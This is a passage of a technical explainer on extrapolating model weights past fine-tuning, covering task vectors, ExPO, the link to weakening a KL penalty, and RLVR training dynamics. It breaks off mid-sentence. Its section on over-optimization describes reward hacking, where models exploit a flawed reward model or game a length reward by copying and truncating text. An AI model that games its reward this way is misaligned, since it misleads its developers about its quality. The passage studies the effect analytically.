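# Extrapolating model weights beyond fine-tuning: gaining accuracy without further training

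## What it means to move a model past its fine-tuned weights

Weight extrapolation makes a new neural network from two existing ones by arithmetic alone. The two are versions of the same model from before and after a stage of training. Subtracting the earlier version's weights (its internal numbers) from the later version's shows how much each weight changed, and moving every weight further in the same direction produces the new network. The result isn't guaranteed to work, but sometimes it does, and sometimes it scores higher than the trained model.

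Those internal numbers are the model's weights. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine how likely the model considers each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) after a given text. Training changes the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs the model on some examples and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each weight to reduce the loss. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one moment during training.

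### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example answers.

Preference training uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically fit a separate reward model to those judgements, then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the pairs of answers directly, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs neither the judgements nor a reward model, because a program checks whether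 the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code passes its tests. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say RLVR is attractive because it replaces a noisy reward model with a fixed rule.

These stages move the weights by very different amounts. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the length of each update as a fraction of the length of the whole set of weights, treated as one long vector. For Olmo-3-7B, an openly released language model, this fraction was about 0.37 for each of two long stretches of pre-training, about 0.15 for the SFT stages, and roughly 0.001 or less for DPO and RLVR. Going "half as far again" therefore moves the weights by 7 or 8% of their length after SFT but by at most about 0.05% after DPO, so the same multiplier can mean very different distances in different studies.

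### The formula, on two weights

Call the weights before the stage θ0 and the weights after it θ1. The update is Δ = θ1 − θ0, taken weight by weight. The new model is

θ0 + λΔ

where the multiplier λ is a single number that somebody chooses. Suppose a model had only two weights, and training moved them from θ0 = (1.0, 2.0) to θ1 = (1.2, 1.9). Then Δ = (0.2, −0.1). With λ = 0 the formula returns the starting model, and with λ = 1 the fine-tuned one. With λ = 0.5 it gives the halfway point, (1.1, 1.95). With λ = 1.5 it gives (1.3, 1.85), a pair of values that training never visited.

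Choosing λ between 0 and 1 is interpolation, and choosing it outside that range is extrapolation. Here, extrapolation means λ above 1 unless the text says otherwise. The formula can also be written as (1 − λ)θ0 + λθ1, a weighted average of the two models. When λ is above 1, the starting model's coefficient is negative. For example, at λ = 1.5 the new model is 1.5 times the fine-tuned model minus 0.5 times the starting model.

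Rounding causes a small practical problem when updates are very small. Most released models use a 16-bit number format with few digits, and after light training many weights have moved by a single step of that format. At λ = 1.5 these weights should move one and a half steps, which the format can't represent, so the computer rounds to one or two. Shiromani points out that this makes the smallest updates coarse.

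### Why points between two models work at all

Even interpolation need not give a usable model. A neural network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so the average of two good settings could easily be a bad one.

Error is often higher on the straight line between two trained networks than at its ends. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, made two copies of a randomly initialised image classifier, trained both on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two trained networks. They define the error barrier as the highest error on that line minus the average error at its two ends, and call two networks linearly mode connected when the barrier is close to zero (under 2 per cent, in their experiments). For every network but the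 smallest, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing.

They then delayed the split, training one network for a while before copying it and training the copies separately. The barrier shrank as the shared training grew longer. It disappeared when the split came after 3% of training for a small network on the CIFAR-10 image set, and after 20% for a larger one, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet photographs. The shared early training seems to be the reason, rather than the shorter time the copies had to drift apart, because giving the copies of two smaller networks a full-length run after the split made no difference.

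Fine-tuning is a case of a very late split. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet pre-trained image model several times on other material, such as chest X-rays and clip art. As expected from a late split, they found no barrier between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They did find a clear barrier between two models trained from random weights, even when both started from identical random weights. The fine-tuned pairs were also closer together, at 178 units apart on clip art, compared with 822 for the pairs trained from scratch.

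Researchers usually describe this by saying that the fine-tuned models sit in one basin, a region of weight space where the loss stays low. Under the formal definition given by Neyshabur and colleagues, if a straight line through two points of a basin is extended just past the basin's edge, the expected loss there must be higher. A shared basin therefore covers the points between two models, but experiments are needed to find how far one can move beyond θ1 before reaching the edge.

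Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, made practical use of the shared basin. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, 72 times on ImageNet with different training settings, and averaged the weights instead of keeping only the best version. The best single model reached 80.38% accuracy, and a plain average of all 72 reached 79.97%. A "greedy soup", which adds a model only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03%. On five other test sets with unusual images, such as sketches and sculptures, both averages beat the best single model by about three points or more.

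The closest relative of extrapolation is a method called WiSE-FT, from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It averages a fine-tuned model with its own starting point, so it uses exactly the line θ0 + λΔ with λ held between 0 and 1. The starting point was again CLIP, which can classify images "zero-shot", without any training on the task, by picking the caption that fits best. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy but cost it accuracy on the five sets of unusual images:

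| Model | λ | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on five shifted test sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Halfway point | 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

The halfway model beat both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. For the unusual images, fine-tuning had in effect gone too far, so moving back toward the original weights helped. Extrapolation assumes that training stopped too soon and moves further along the same line. Which direction works better depends on the training run and on what is measured.

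None of this is guaranteed. *MERGETUNE* (2026) reports high barriers between zero-shot and fine-tuned vision-language models, the same pairing that worked for WiSE-FT. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that the barrier between fine-tuned language models grows the longer each one trains. The barrier stayed moderate even for heavily overtrained models, but those used LoRA, which confines each update to a small number of independent directions and so may limit how far the models move. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives two reasons to expect well-behaved lines between fine-tuned language models, their long shared training history and their size, but adds that neither makes an arbitrary pair safe to combine.

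A shared history isn't strictly necessary either. Swapping two neurons and their connections changes a network's weights but not what it computes, so two networks can look far apart only because their neurons are in a different order. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) resolved symmetries of this sort to lower the barriers between independently trained language models. The barriers fell to near zero for medium-sized models and to small values for models with billions of weights.

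In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) tested such aligned pairs of image classifiers. Moving about a tenth of the way from one network towards the other raised accuracy slightly, by an average of 0.18 percentage points for networks 16 times the standard width. Accuracy then fell as the move approached the midpoint. Moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect, so the gain depends on moving towards something that training produced.

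### Task vectors

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the update Δ a task vector and treated it as an object that one can store, combine and apply to any model of the same architecture. They studied negation, addition and analogy.

Negation subtracts the vector, which is the same as setting λ below 0, so it extrapolates backwards, away from the fine-tuned model. In one experiment, fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments made 57% of its outputs toxic. Subtracting that update from the original model cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% and barely changed its ability to predict ordinary text. A random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

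Addition combines several task vectors in one model. For pairs of image tasks, the combined model kept an average of 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With all eight tasks in one model, the average was 91.2%. Analogy builds a vector for a task that lacks labelled data. For example, the vector for judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews was the vector for judging Amazon reviews plus the difference between a model trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text.

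Each of these operations produces a vector that is then multiplied by λ. Applying a single task vector with λ above 1 is weight extrapolation in the sense used here, though Ilharco and colleagues treated λ as a setting to tune rather than as an operation in its own right.

### Which two models define the line

The formula works with any two models of the same shape. Researchers have chosen the two models in three ways, and a good result means something different for each.

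Extrapolation most often follows the line from a starting model through its fine-tuned successor, θ1, and succeeds if the new model beats θ1. ExPO, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, extends the line from an SFT model through the same model after preference training. They first tested models between the two and found that reward-model scores generally rose from the SFT model to the preference-trained one, which suggested that going further might help. *RISE* (2026) extrapolates in the same way from a model before and after a run of post-training, and contrasts this with model soups, which stay inside the range from 0 to 1.

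A line can also pass through two checkpoints of a single training run to predict a later one. λ then describes how far ahead in training the prediction reaches. If the checkpoints come from steps t0 and t1 and the target is step t′, then λ = (t′ − t0)/(t1 − t0). Wang and colleagues used steps 0 and 300 to predict step 900, which gives λ = 3. If they had started from step 100 instead, the same target would have given λ = 800/200 = 4. λ corresponds to training time only if the weights keep moving in a steady direction at a steady pace, and a successful prediction may only match a checkpoint that finishing the run would have produced. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes similar predictions from a series of early checkpoints instead of two.

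The line can also join two siblings, models trained separately from one parent. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng (a different Zheng), Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained code-writing models from one SFT checkpoint with rewards that differed only in strictness. The lenient version rewarded programs that passed the small tests, while the strict version rewarded only those that also handled large inputs. Neither sibling comes before the other, so θ0 (lenient) and θ1 (strict) are just labels for the two ends. Going beyond λ = 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes the strict model, and going below 0 exaggerates whatever distinguishes the lenient one.

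An example with two weights shows the difference. Let the parent be (1.0, 2.0) and the siblings (1.2, 1.9) and (1.2, 1.8). Both runs raised the first weight to 1.2, so only the second weight changes along the line through the siblings. At λ = 1.5 the result is (1.2, 1.75), which keeps the change the siblings share. The parent is not on the line. This is also why Zheng and colleagues insist that the pair share a starting point and differ in only one respect. Otherwise the direction combines several changes, and nobody can tell which one caused the effects of moving further along it.

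The papers use different letters for the multiplier. ExPO's α is the easiest to misread because it measures only the distance past the fine-tuned model, so an α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1.5.

| Work | Original coefficient | Value of λ | Model at λ = 0 | Model at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues on WiSE-FT | α | α | zero-shot | fine-tuned |
| Ilharco and colleagues | λ | λ | pre-trained | fine-tuned |
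| Zheng and colleagues on ExPO | α | 1 + α | SFT | preference-trained |
| *RISE* | β | β | before post-training | after post-training |
| Wang and colleagues | β | β | step t0 | step t1 |
| Zheng and colleagues on code rewards | α | α | lenient reward | strict reward |

### What "without further training" leaves out

Computing θ0 + λΔ takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition per weight, and the resulting model takes no more compute to run than the old one. This step needs no gradient updates, but it relies on the training that already produced θ1, and someone still has to choose λ because the formula does not supply it. Researchers usually build several candidates with different values of λ, run each on a set of prompts, score the answers and keep the best model.

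Searching for how far to extrapolate usually takes much less computation than training. Zheng and colleagues report that, for an ExPO model with seven billion weights, the search took about half an hour on one graphics processor, compared with about 12 processor-hours for the full preference training. The search requires prompts and a way to score the answers, for which they used 1,000 instructions and a reward model.

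Researchers can also mislead themselves by trying many multipliers and reporting the best score on the same test questions, because that score partly reflects luck. Kiss and colleagues show the size of this effect in pairs of networks whose neurons they had not aligned. A multiplier fixed in advance from training data lowered test accuracy by 0.07 points on average, but when they picked the best multiplier on the test set itself, the same pairs showed a gain of 0.06.

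## Theory: when a further step in the same direction helps

A search over multipliers can show that going past θ1 raised one model's score. Expecting the same of another model requires an argument about how the score changes along the line, and the best-known argument is incomplete.

### The first-order argument behind ExPO

Zheng and colleagues justify ExPO with a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a smooth curve as a straight line over a short enough stretch. Let ω(θ) measure how well the model with weights θ meets human preferences. ω cannot be computed directly, so they use an average reward-model score as a proxy. They assume that preference training helped, so that ω(θ1) is greater than ω(θ0), and that the update Δ is small. In Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the preference-training update is about 1/28 the length of the SFT update before it.

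1. Near θ0, ω(θ0 + λΔ) ≈ ω(θ0) + λ∇ω(θ0)·Δ. Here ∇ω(θ0) is the gradient of the score, and its product with Δ is a single number, the slope of the score along the line as it leaves θ0.
2. Setting λ = 1 and rearranging gives ∇ω(θ0)·Δ ≈ ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive by assumption.
3. Setting λ = 1 + α, with α positive and small, gives ω(θ0 + (1 + α)Δ) ≈ ω(θ1) + α∇ω(θ0)·Δ.
4. The last term is positive, so the extrapolated model scores higher than θ1.

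Step 3 relies on the slope at θ0, but extrapolating from θ1 depends on the slope there, ∇ω(θ1)·Δ. That slope can be negative even when θ1 scores higher than θ0, because the score may have peaked between them. The straight-line approximation also has no maximum, so taken literally it implies that the score would rise forever.

Zheng and colleagues scored interpolated models only for λ from 0 to 1. Rising scores in that range rule out a peak well short of θ1, and if the score is still climbing as λ reaches 1, a small enough further step must help. The interpolated scores don't show how large that step can be. The fully trained Zephyr model scored 2.74 reward points above its SFT parent, so a straight line would add another 0.82 by λ = 1.3. Zheng and colleagues measured a gain of 0.36, so the curve was already flattening.

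### A curve with a top

The simplest curve that bends is a quadratic. Write the gain over the starting model as

gain = aλ − (b/2)λ²

where a is the slope at θ0 and b measures how quickly that slope falls. The slope at any point is a − bλ, so the gain peaks at λ = a/b and returns to zero at twice that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 has gained 0.8. The gain peaks at 1.25 when λ = 2.5 and is gone by λ = 5.

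If a stays at 1 and b rises to 1.25, the gain at λ = 1 is 0.375, so training still helped and ExPO's starting assumption still holds. But the gain peaks at λ = 0.8 and falls to only 0.09 by λ = 1.5. The two cases differ in whether a/b is above or below 1, and comparing θ0 with θ1 doesn't show which is true.

If training had reached a maximum of ω itself, the slope of ω at θ1 would be zero in every direction, including Δ, and a small further step would gain nothing. Explaining why extrapolation helps therefore requires a reason why training stopped short of the best score.

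The simplest reason a further step can help is that the model was under-trained, perhaps because the run ended early or used a low learning rate. Consistent with this, ExPO's search selected much larger multipliers for runs that were cut short. But further improvement may not lie along Δ, because training paths curve.

A penalty may also have limited training. Preference training usually penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, so it can converge completely without reaching the highest possible reward.

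A further step may also help because the training loss and the measured score differ. SFT lowers the loss on example answers, while a benchmark counts correct answers, so the loss can be lowest at one point on the line and accuracy highest at another. The same mismatch can make a further step hurt, since a model can be past its best accuracy while its loss is still falling.

### How accuracy changes along the line

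Accuracy on any one question is either 0 or 1, so it does not change smoothly. It jumps when the right answer's score rises above or falls below that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

A classifier with two options gives each a logit, a raw score that it later converts into a probability, and picks the option with the larger logit. We assume for now that logits change in proportion to λ. On question 1, the wrong option's logit starts at 2.0 and fine-tuning changes it by −0.2, while the right option's starts at 1.0 and changes by +0.6. On question 2, the wrong option's logit starts at 1.0 and changes by +0.6, while the right option's starts at 2.0 and changes by −0.2.

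| Logits (wrong, right) | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2.0, 1.0 (incorrect) | 1.8, 1.6 (incorrect) | 1.6, 2.2 (correct) |
| Question 2 | 1.0, 2.0 (correct) | 1.6, 1.8 (correct) | 2.2, 1.6 (incorrect) |

On question 1, fine-tuning moved the logits toward the correct answer but not far enough to change the model's answer, and extrapolation corrects it. On question 2, fine-tuning moved the logits toward a wrong answer. The model still answers correctly after fine-tuning, but extrapolation makes it answer wrongly. Both answers change at λ = 1.25, where the logits are equal.

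Accuracy over a whole test goes up with each flip from wrong to right and down with each flip from right to wrong. It rises past λ = 1 if more wrong answers are close to becoming right than right answers are close to becoming wrong. The accuracy of θ1 alone doesn't show how many answers are in either group. Loss can also rise while accuracy stays the same. For the two questions, accuracy stays at one out of two between λ = 1 and λ = 2, while the average cross-entropy loss (minus the log of the probability given to the right option) rises from 0.70 to 0.74.

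A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A small change in the logits can therefore flip one token early in a solution and lead to a completely different answer.

### Why multiplying the change amounts to weakening the penalty

For preference training there is a sharper result than the Taylor argument. It begins from the penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of the log of the new probability divided by the old one. RLHF seeks the model π that maximises

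average reward − β × KL(π from π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. (This β is unrelated to the β that some papers use for the extrapolation multiplier.) As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and the penalty is there to limit this.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect of changing β after training. Here r is the reward for an answer y to a prompt x.

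1. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r/β). It takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward.
2. Taking logs, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) = r/β − log Z, where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. Multiplying that change by λ and adding it back to log π_ref gives log π_ref + λr/β, plus a constant.
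4. Undoing the logs gives a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/(β/λ)), which is the best model for a penalty of β/λ.

So multiplying the change in log-probabilities by 2 or by 1/2 is the same as having trained with the penalty divided by that number.

This also repairs the Taylor argument when penalised training has converged. The slopes of the reward and the penalty then cancel at θ1. KL is normally still growing there as the model moves away from its start, so reward must be growing too. A further small step along Δ therefore raises the average reward, however long the training ran.

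In an expansion by Shiromani, KL from the starting model grows with the square of λ near θ0, so doubling λ roughly quadruples it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL during training. If the same held along the extrapolation line, reward would rise linearly with λ and KL with λ², as in the quadratic model.

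The derivation also covers DPO, because DPO's objective has the same optimum. SFT has no reward or β, so the derivation does not cover it. One could define the reward as whatever SFT made more likely, but that only restates the update and gives no reason to go further in the same direction.

### Over-optimization of a flawed reward

A weaker penalty helps only as far as the reward deserves trust. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a dull answer 80% of the time, a good one 19.99% and a junk one 0.01%. Their true qualities are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model gets the first two right but mistakenly scores the junk answer 5. With β = 1, the formula gives:

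| λ | Equivalent penalty | Dull (%) | Good (%) | Junk (%) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 80.0 | 20.0 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 58.9 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 4.2 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 17.9 | 33.0 | 49.2 | 2.79 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.5 | 4.94 | −0.97 |

The average reward rises all the way down the table, but true quality improves slightly at λ = 1.3 and then collapses. This is because, as λ grows, the exponential eventually puts most of the probability on the answer with the highest reward, no matter how rare it was. The mistake was barely noticeable at λ = 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes practical RLHF as a similar compromise, in which training moves the model far enough to improve its behaviour but not so far that the reward stops being reliable.

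Liu and colleagues produced the same pattern on purpose. They trained a small summarisation model with a reward that checked only whether the summary was between 40 and 50 tokens long. A model can earn this reward by copying the source text and cutting it off at the right place. As λ rose, the length reward rose, both for models retrained with the weaker penalty and for models adjusted by the formula. But a larger language model acting as judge preferred the summaries less and less often.

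*RISE* shows that the extrapolated distribution minimises λ times the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model minus (λ − 1) times the KL divergence from the starting model. When λ is above 1, the second term pushes the model away from its starting point, whether or not the original update was an improvement.

### What changes when the step is taken in the weights

Applying the penalty derivation to weight extrapolation requires several assumptions, because the derivation multiplies a change in log-probabilities rather than a change in weights.

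The derivation assumes that training finds the best of all possible distributions, but a real run only approximates it. As a result, two procedures with the same optimum can produce different models, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows. One of its methods trains in rounds and resets the reference model to the current model after each. If every round converged, the result after i rounds would equal that of training against the original reference with penalty β/i. In the experiments, lowering the penalty on that schedule without resets beat a fixed penalty but did worse than resetting. The paper attributes this to the resets keeping the model close to the region where the reward model had already proved good.

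The derivation also concerns whole answers, and summing the probabilities of every possible answer is infeasible. Liu and colleagues instead apply the formula one token at a time, which amounts to computing logits λ × (fine-tuned) + (1 − λ) × (reference) at each step. They compared this approximation with models retrained at each penalty. On a summarisation task, a judge's win rates for the two agreed well, even above λ = 1. A stricter measure was how often a model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability, and on this the gap between the approximation and the retrained models widened as λ grew. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same relation to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, and values between 0 and 1 were again the most stable.

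Finally, the logits would have to change in proportion to the weights. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, moving the weights and moving the logits give identical models. At other values of λ, they agree exactly only if the network's logits are a linear function of its weights, and *RISE* notes that they are not. Liu and colleagues tried combining weights in Zephyr-7B and found that it worked, but with some loss of performance.

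The length of an update in weight space is a poor guide to how much it changes the outputs, so the small updates that ExPO appeals to don't guarantee near-linearity. Shiromani compared the KL produced by real updates with the KL produced by random updates of the same length. The ratio of real to random was about 5 for SFT, but ranged from 378 to 22,570 for released DPO models. A DPO update is tiny, but it points in a direction to which the outputs are extremely sensitive.

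That sensitivity also changes during a run. When Shiromani repeated the DPO training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, the ratio fell from about 3,300 early in training to about 1,450–1,500 at the end, so later weight changes had less effect per unit of length. This may partly explain why early checkpoints tolerate larger multipliers, although a shorter update would have the same effect on its own. In reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics, the ratio stayed roughly level, between 200 and 320.

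### Why reinforcement learning might hold a steady direction

The penalty argument cannot explain the gains that Wang and colleagues found in RLVR, because the training runs they report used no KL penalty. They explain the gains by arguing that RLVR keeps pushing the weights in the same direction, so extending the line through two checkpoints roughly continues the training path.

Their Theorem 1 is about GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used RLVR algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and checks each one to assign a reward. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

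Let p be the share of correct answers and σ = √(p(1 − p)) the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong reward. For every correct answer, take the direction in weight space that would most quickly make it more likely, as measured at θ0, and let v be the average of these directions. With δ for the distance the weights have moved from θ0, the theorem states that the GRPO gradient g satisfies

‖g − (p/σ)v‖ ≤ (K + 2κ)δ/σ + 2CLδ²/σ

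The left side is the gap between the gradient and a multiple of the fixed vector v. On the right, K measures how much the directions for different correct answers vary, κ how fast those directions turn as the weights move, L how long they can be, and C the curvature of the model's probabilities. At the start, δ is zero and the gradient points exactly along v. As the weights move further from the start, the bound allows the gradient to turn further from v.

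The proof replaces each answer's current direction with its direction at θ0, which adds an error of at most 2κδ/σ. It then rewrites the current probabilities in terms of the starting ones, which introduces K and the squared term. The strength of the push, p/σ, equals √(p/(1 − p)). It stays between 0.5 and 2 while the model gets 20% to 80% of answers right, so the pace is fairly steady too. At 99%, it would be about 10.

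The main assumption is "lazy training", meaning that the weights stay in a neighbourhood of θ0 where the directions hardly change, so κδ is much smaller than 1. The proof also assumes a fixed pool of prompts and leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that GRPO uses to limit each step. Wang and colleagues think the lazy training assumption may fail in very long runs.

The theorem is in some tension with the experiments. It assumes lazy training, in which weights move only a little, but Wang and colleagues reject small updates as the cause of the straight paths they measured, because weights that moved by more than 5% also followed straight paths. They attribute the straightness mainly to noise in RLVR's rewards, which leaves only the most frequent patterns to add up over many steps. The theorem doesn't include this noise, because it concerns the expected gradient. It makes a steady direction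 plausible near θ0 but doesn't establish their explanation for it.

Results from Wei and colleagues suggest that the steadiness weakens as training continues. They forecast the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model from its first 75 steps of RLVR and compared the forecasts with the real run. By step 500, the direction similarity between the forecast and real updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, had fallen from 0.72 to 0.35. The forecast update had grown from 1.26 to 2.70 times the length of the real one.

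### From straight weights to nearly straight outputs

Even perfectly straight movement in the weights would not guarantee straight movement in the outputs, because each layer multiplies its weights by an input that earlier layers are changing at the same time. Wang and colleagues write this out for one layer. If the weights at time t are W0 + tΔW and the input is x0 + tΔx, the output is

W0x0 + t(ΔWx0 + W0Δx) + t²ΔWΔx

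which is quadratic in time. In a representative layer they found the squared term uniformly small. Most of the change came from W0Δx, the old weights acting on an input that earlier layers had altered.

A one-weight example shows why the squared term starts small but does not stay small. Let W0 and x0 be 1, and let the weight and input each grow by 0.01 per unit of time. At t = 1, the linear part of the change is 0.02 and the squared part is 0.0001, or about 0.5% of the total change. The squared part rises to nearly 5% of the change at t = 10 and a third at t = 100. Extrapolation raises t beyond the range covered by training, where the squared term grows fastest, so it may no longer be safe to ignore. The expansion also assumes that the layer's input moves in a straight line, which requires the outputs of all earlier layers to change linearly too.

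### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

One can remove the non-linearity by design. Tangent-space fine-tuning, also called linearized fine-tuning, replaces the network f with its first-order expansion around the pre-trained weights:

f_lin(x; θ0 + Δ) = f(x; θ0) + Δ·∇f(x; θ0)

The outputs of this substitute are exactly linear in the weights, though they can still depend on the input x in complicated ways. Extrapolating its weights is therefore the same as extrapolating its logits, and the answers in the two-question example flip at exactly the calculated values of λ. The cross-entropy loss is also convex along the line, so it can fall to a minimum and rise again but cannot dip a second time. Extrapolation can still do harm, as in question 2, where the logits were exactly linear but the answer became wrong at λ = 2.

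Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested whether ordinary fine-tuning already behaves this way. They fine-tuned CLIP image models of three sizes on eight tasks, then inserted the resulting updates into the linearized version of each model. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, accuracy would have survived the swap. It dropped significantly at every size. The same held when they added all eight task vectors to one model (average accuracy over the eight tasks, in %):

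| Model and update | ViT-B/32 (smallest) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no update | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary model, ordinary updates | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Linearized model, ordinary updates | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Linearized model, updates trained in linearized form | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

The drop of between 10 and 14 points from the second row to the third is the part of the benefit that a first-order account does not explain. So the outputs of these models did not change in proportion to Δ, even between λ = 0 and λ = 1. The last row suggests that training in linearized form produces updates that combine better. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) likewise credits tangent-space methods with making combinations of task vectors more predictable.

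Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also measured how much two task vectors interfere with each other when added to the same ordinary model. They counted how often the combined model's prediction differed from that of the model with only the relevant task vector. Disagreements were rare close to θ0 and became more common once both multipliers exceeded 1. This suggests caution when extrapolating a merged model, but it does not directly apply to a single update. Results for image classifiers also do not establish how linear preference training is in language models.

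### Why the theory gives no safe multiplier in advance

Under the quadratic model, scores at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 are enough to fix a and b and so calculate the best λ, but small errors in those scores can change the result a lot. In the earlier example with the peak at 2.5, the true gains at 0.5 and 1 are 0.45 and 0.80. Measuring the gain at 0.5 as 0.43 moves the calculated peak to 3.8, and measuring it as 0.47 moves the peak to 1.9. Real scores also need not follow a quadratic beyond the measured points.

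The other results don't determine how far to extrapolate either. Theorem 1 bounds how far the gradient can turn, using constants that depend on the model, but it concerns the direction of training rather than whether the model improves along the way. The penalty relation converts λ into a penalty of β/λ but doesn't identify the best penalty. On one summarisation task, Liu and colleagues found that a model they trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning, improved with a weaker penalty (λ above 1), while a model they trained with DPO at the same nominal β = 0.1 did better with a stronger one (λ below 1).

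The multiplier still has to be found by trial and error, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation of ExPO. Wang and colleagues likewise advise tuning it on a validation set for each task.

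## Supervised fine-tuning: sweeps of the multiplier

Searching for a good multiplier is simplest in supervised fine-tuning, because the tasks usually have right answers that can be counted. But the best-known early sweeps stopped at λ = 1, so they could not have found a gain from larger multipliers.

### Early grids ended at the fine-tuned model

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models of three sizes on eight classification tasks, for 2,000 steps each. The tasks included recognising car models, textures, traffic signs, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. When they added task vectors together, they multiplied the sum by one coefficient, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and kept the value that scored best on held-out images. For a single task, they used the ordinary fine-tuned model as the reference and did not look for a better multiplier. In their subtraction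 experiments, λ ran from 0 to −1 in steps of the same size.

For sums of task vectors, coefficients between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, although the best value varied a lot between combinations. These values are well inside the grid, which stopped at 1, so a wider grid would probably have helped little. Even with such small coefficients, the merged model can still be far from the pre-trained one, because vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other. If eight of them had equal length and were exactly at right angles, their sum would be √8, or about 2.8, times as long as one of them. Multiplying the sum by 0.3 to 0.5 would move the weights about 0.85 to 1.4 times as far as one fine-tuning run, but only 30 to 50% of the way along each task's own direction.

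Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated this set-up with the same tasks and grid, and the best coefficient was again typically below 1. Their map of the interference between two task vectors covered coefficients up to 3 but did not include accuracy. They attribute the low best coefficients to that interference, so a best coefficient of 0.4 for a merged model does not indicate the best λ for a single update.

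Later work on merging has mostly kept to the same range. *MOMO* (2026), which merges models for orbital images of Mars, varied the coefficient from 0.1 to 1.0. Scores were largely stable at first, then fell past some threshold on most datasets. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) scaled pairs of language-model updates by up to 1.2 each and measured how far the combined model's token probabilities departed from those expected if the updates' effects on the logits simply added up. On coding prompts, this departure was 6.9 points larger for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. The difference shrank to 0.3 points when the same prompts were put in the fine-tuning template. A sweep that scores models only in the training format could therefore miss side effects that appear in other formats.

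In older work, Ilharco and colleagues found that the direction from the pre-trained weights to the current ones settles early in a run and then barely changes, which makes it plausible to extrapolate from an early checkpoint. But when they combined vectors from early checkpoints for two of the image tasks, accuracy stopped rising after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps, so extrapolation may add little on tasks this easy.

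### ExMe: extrapolating from the pre-trained model

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation Merging*, went past 1 after SFT. Their method, ExMe, has three stages:

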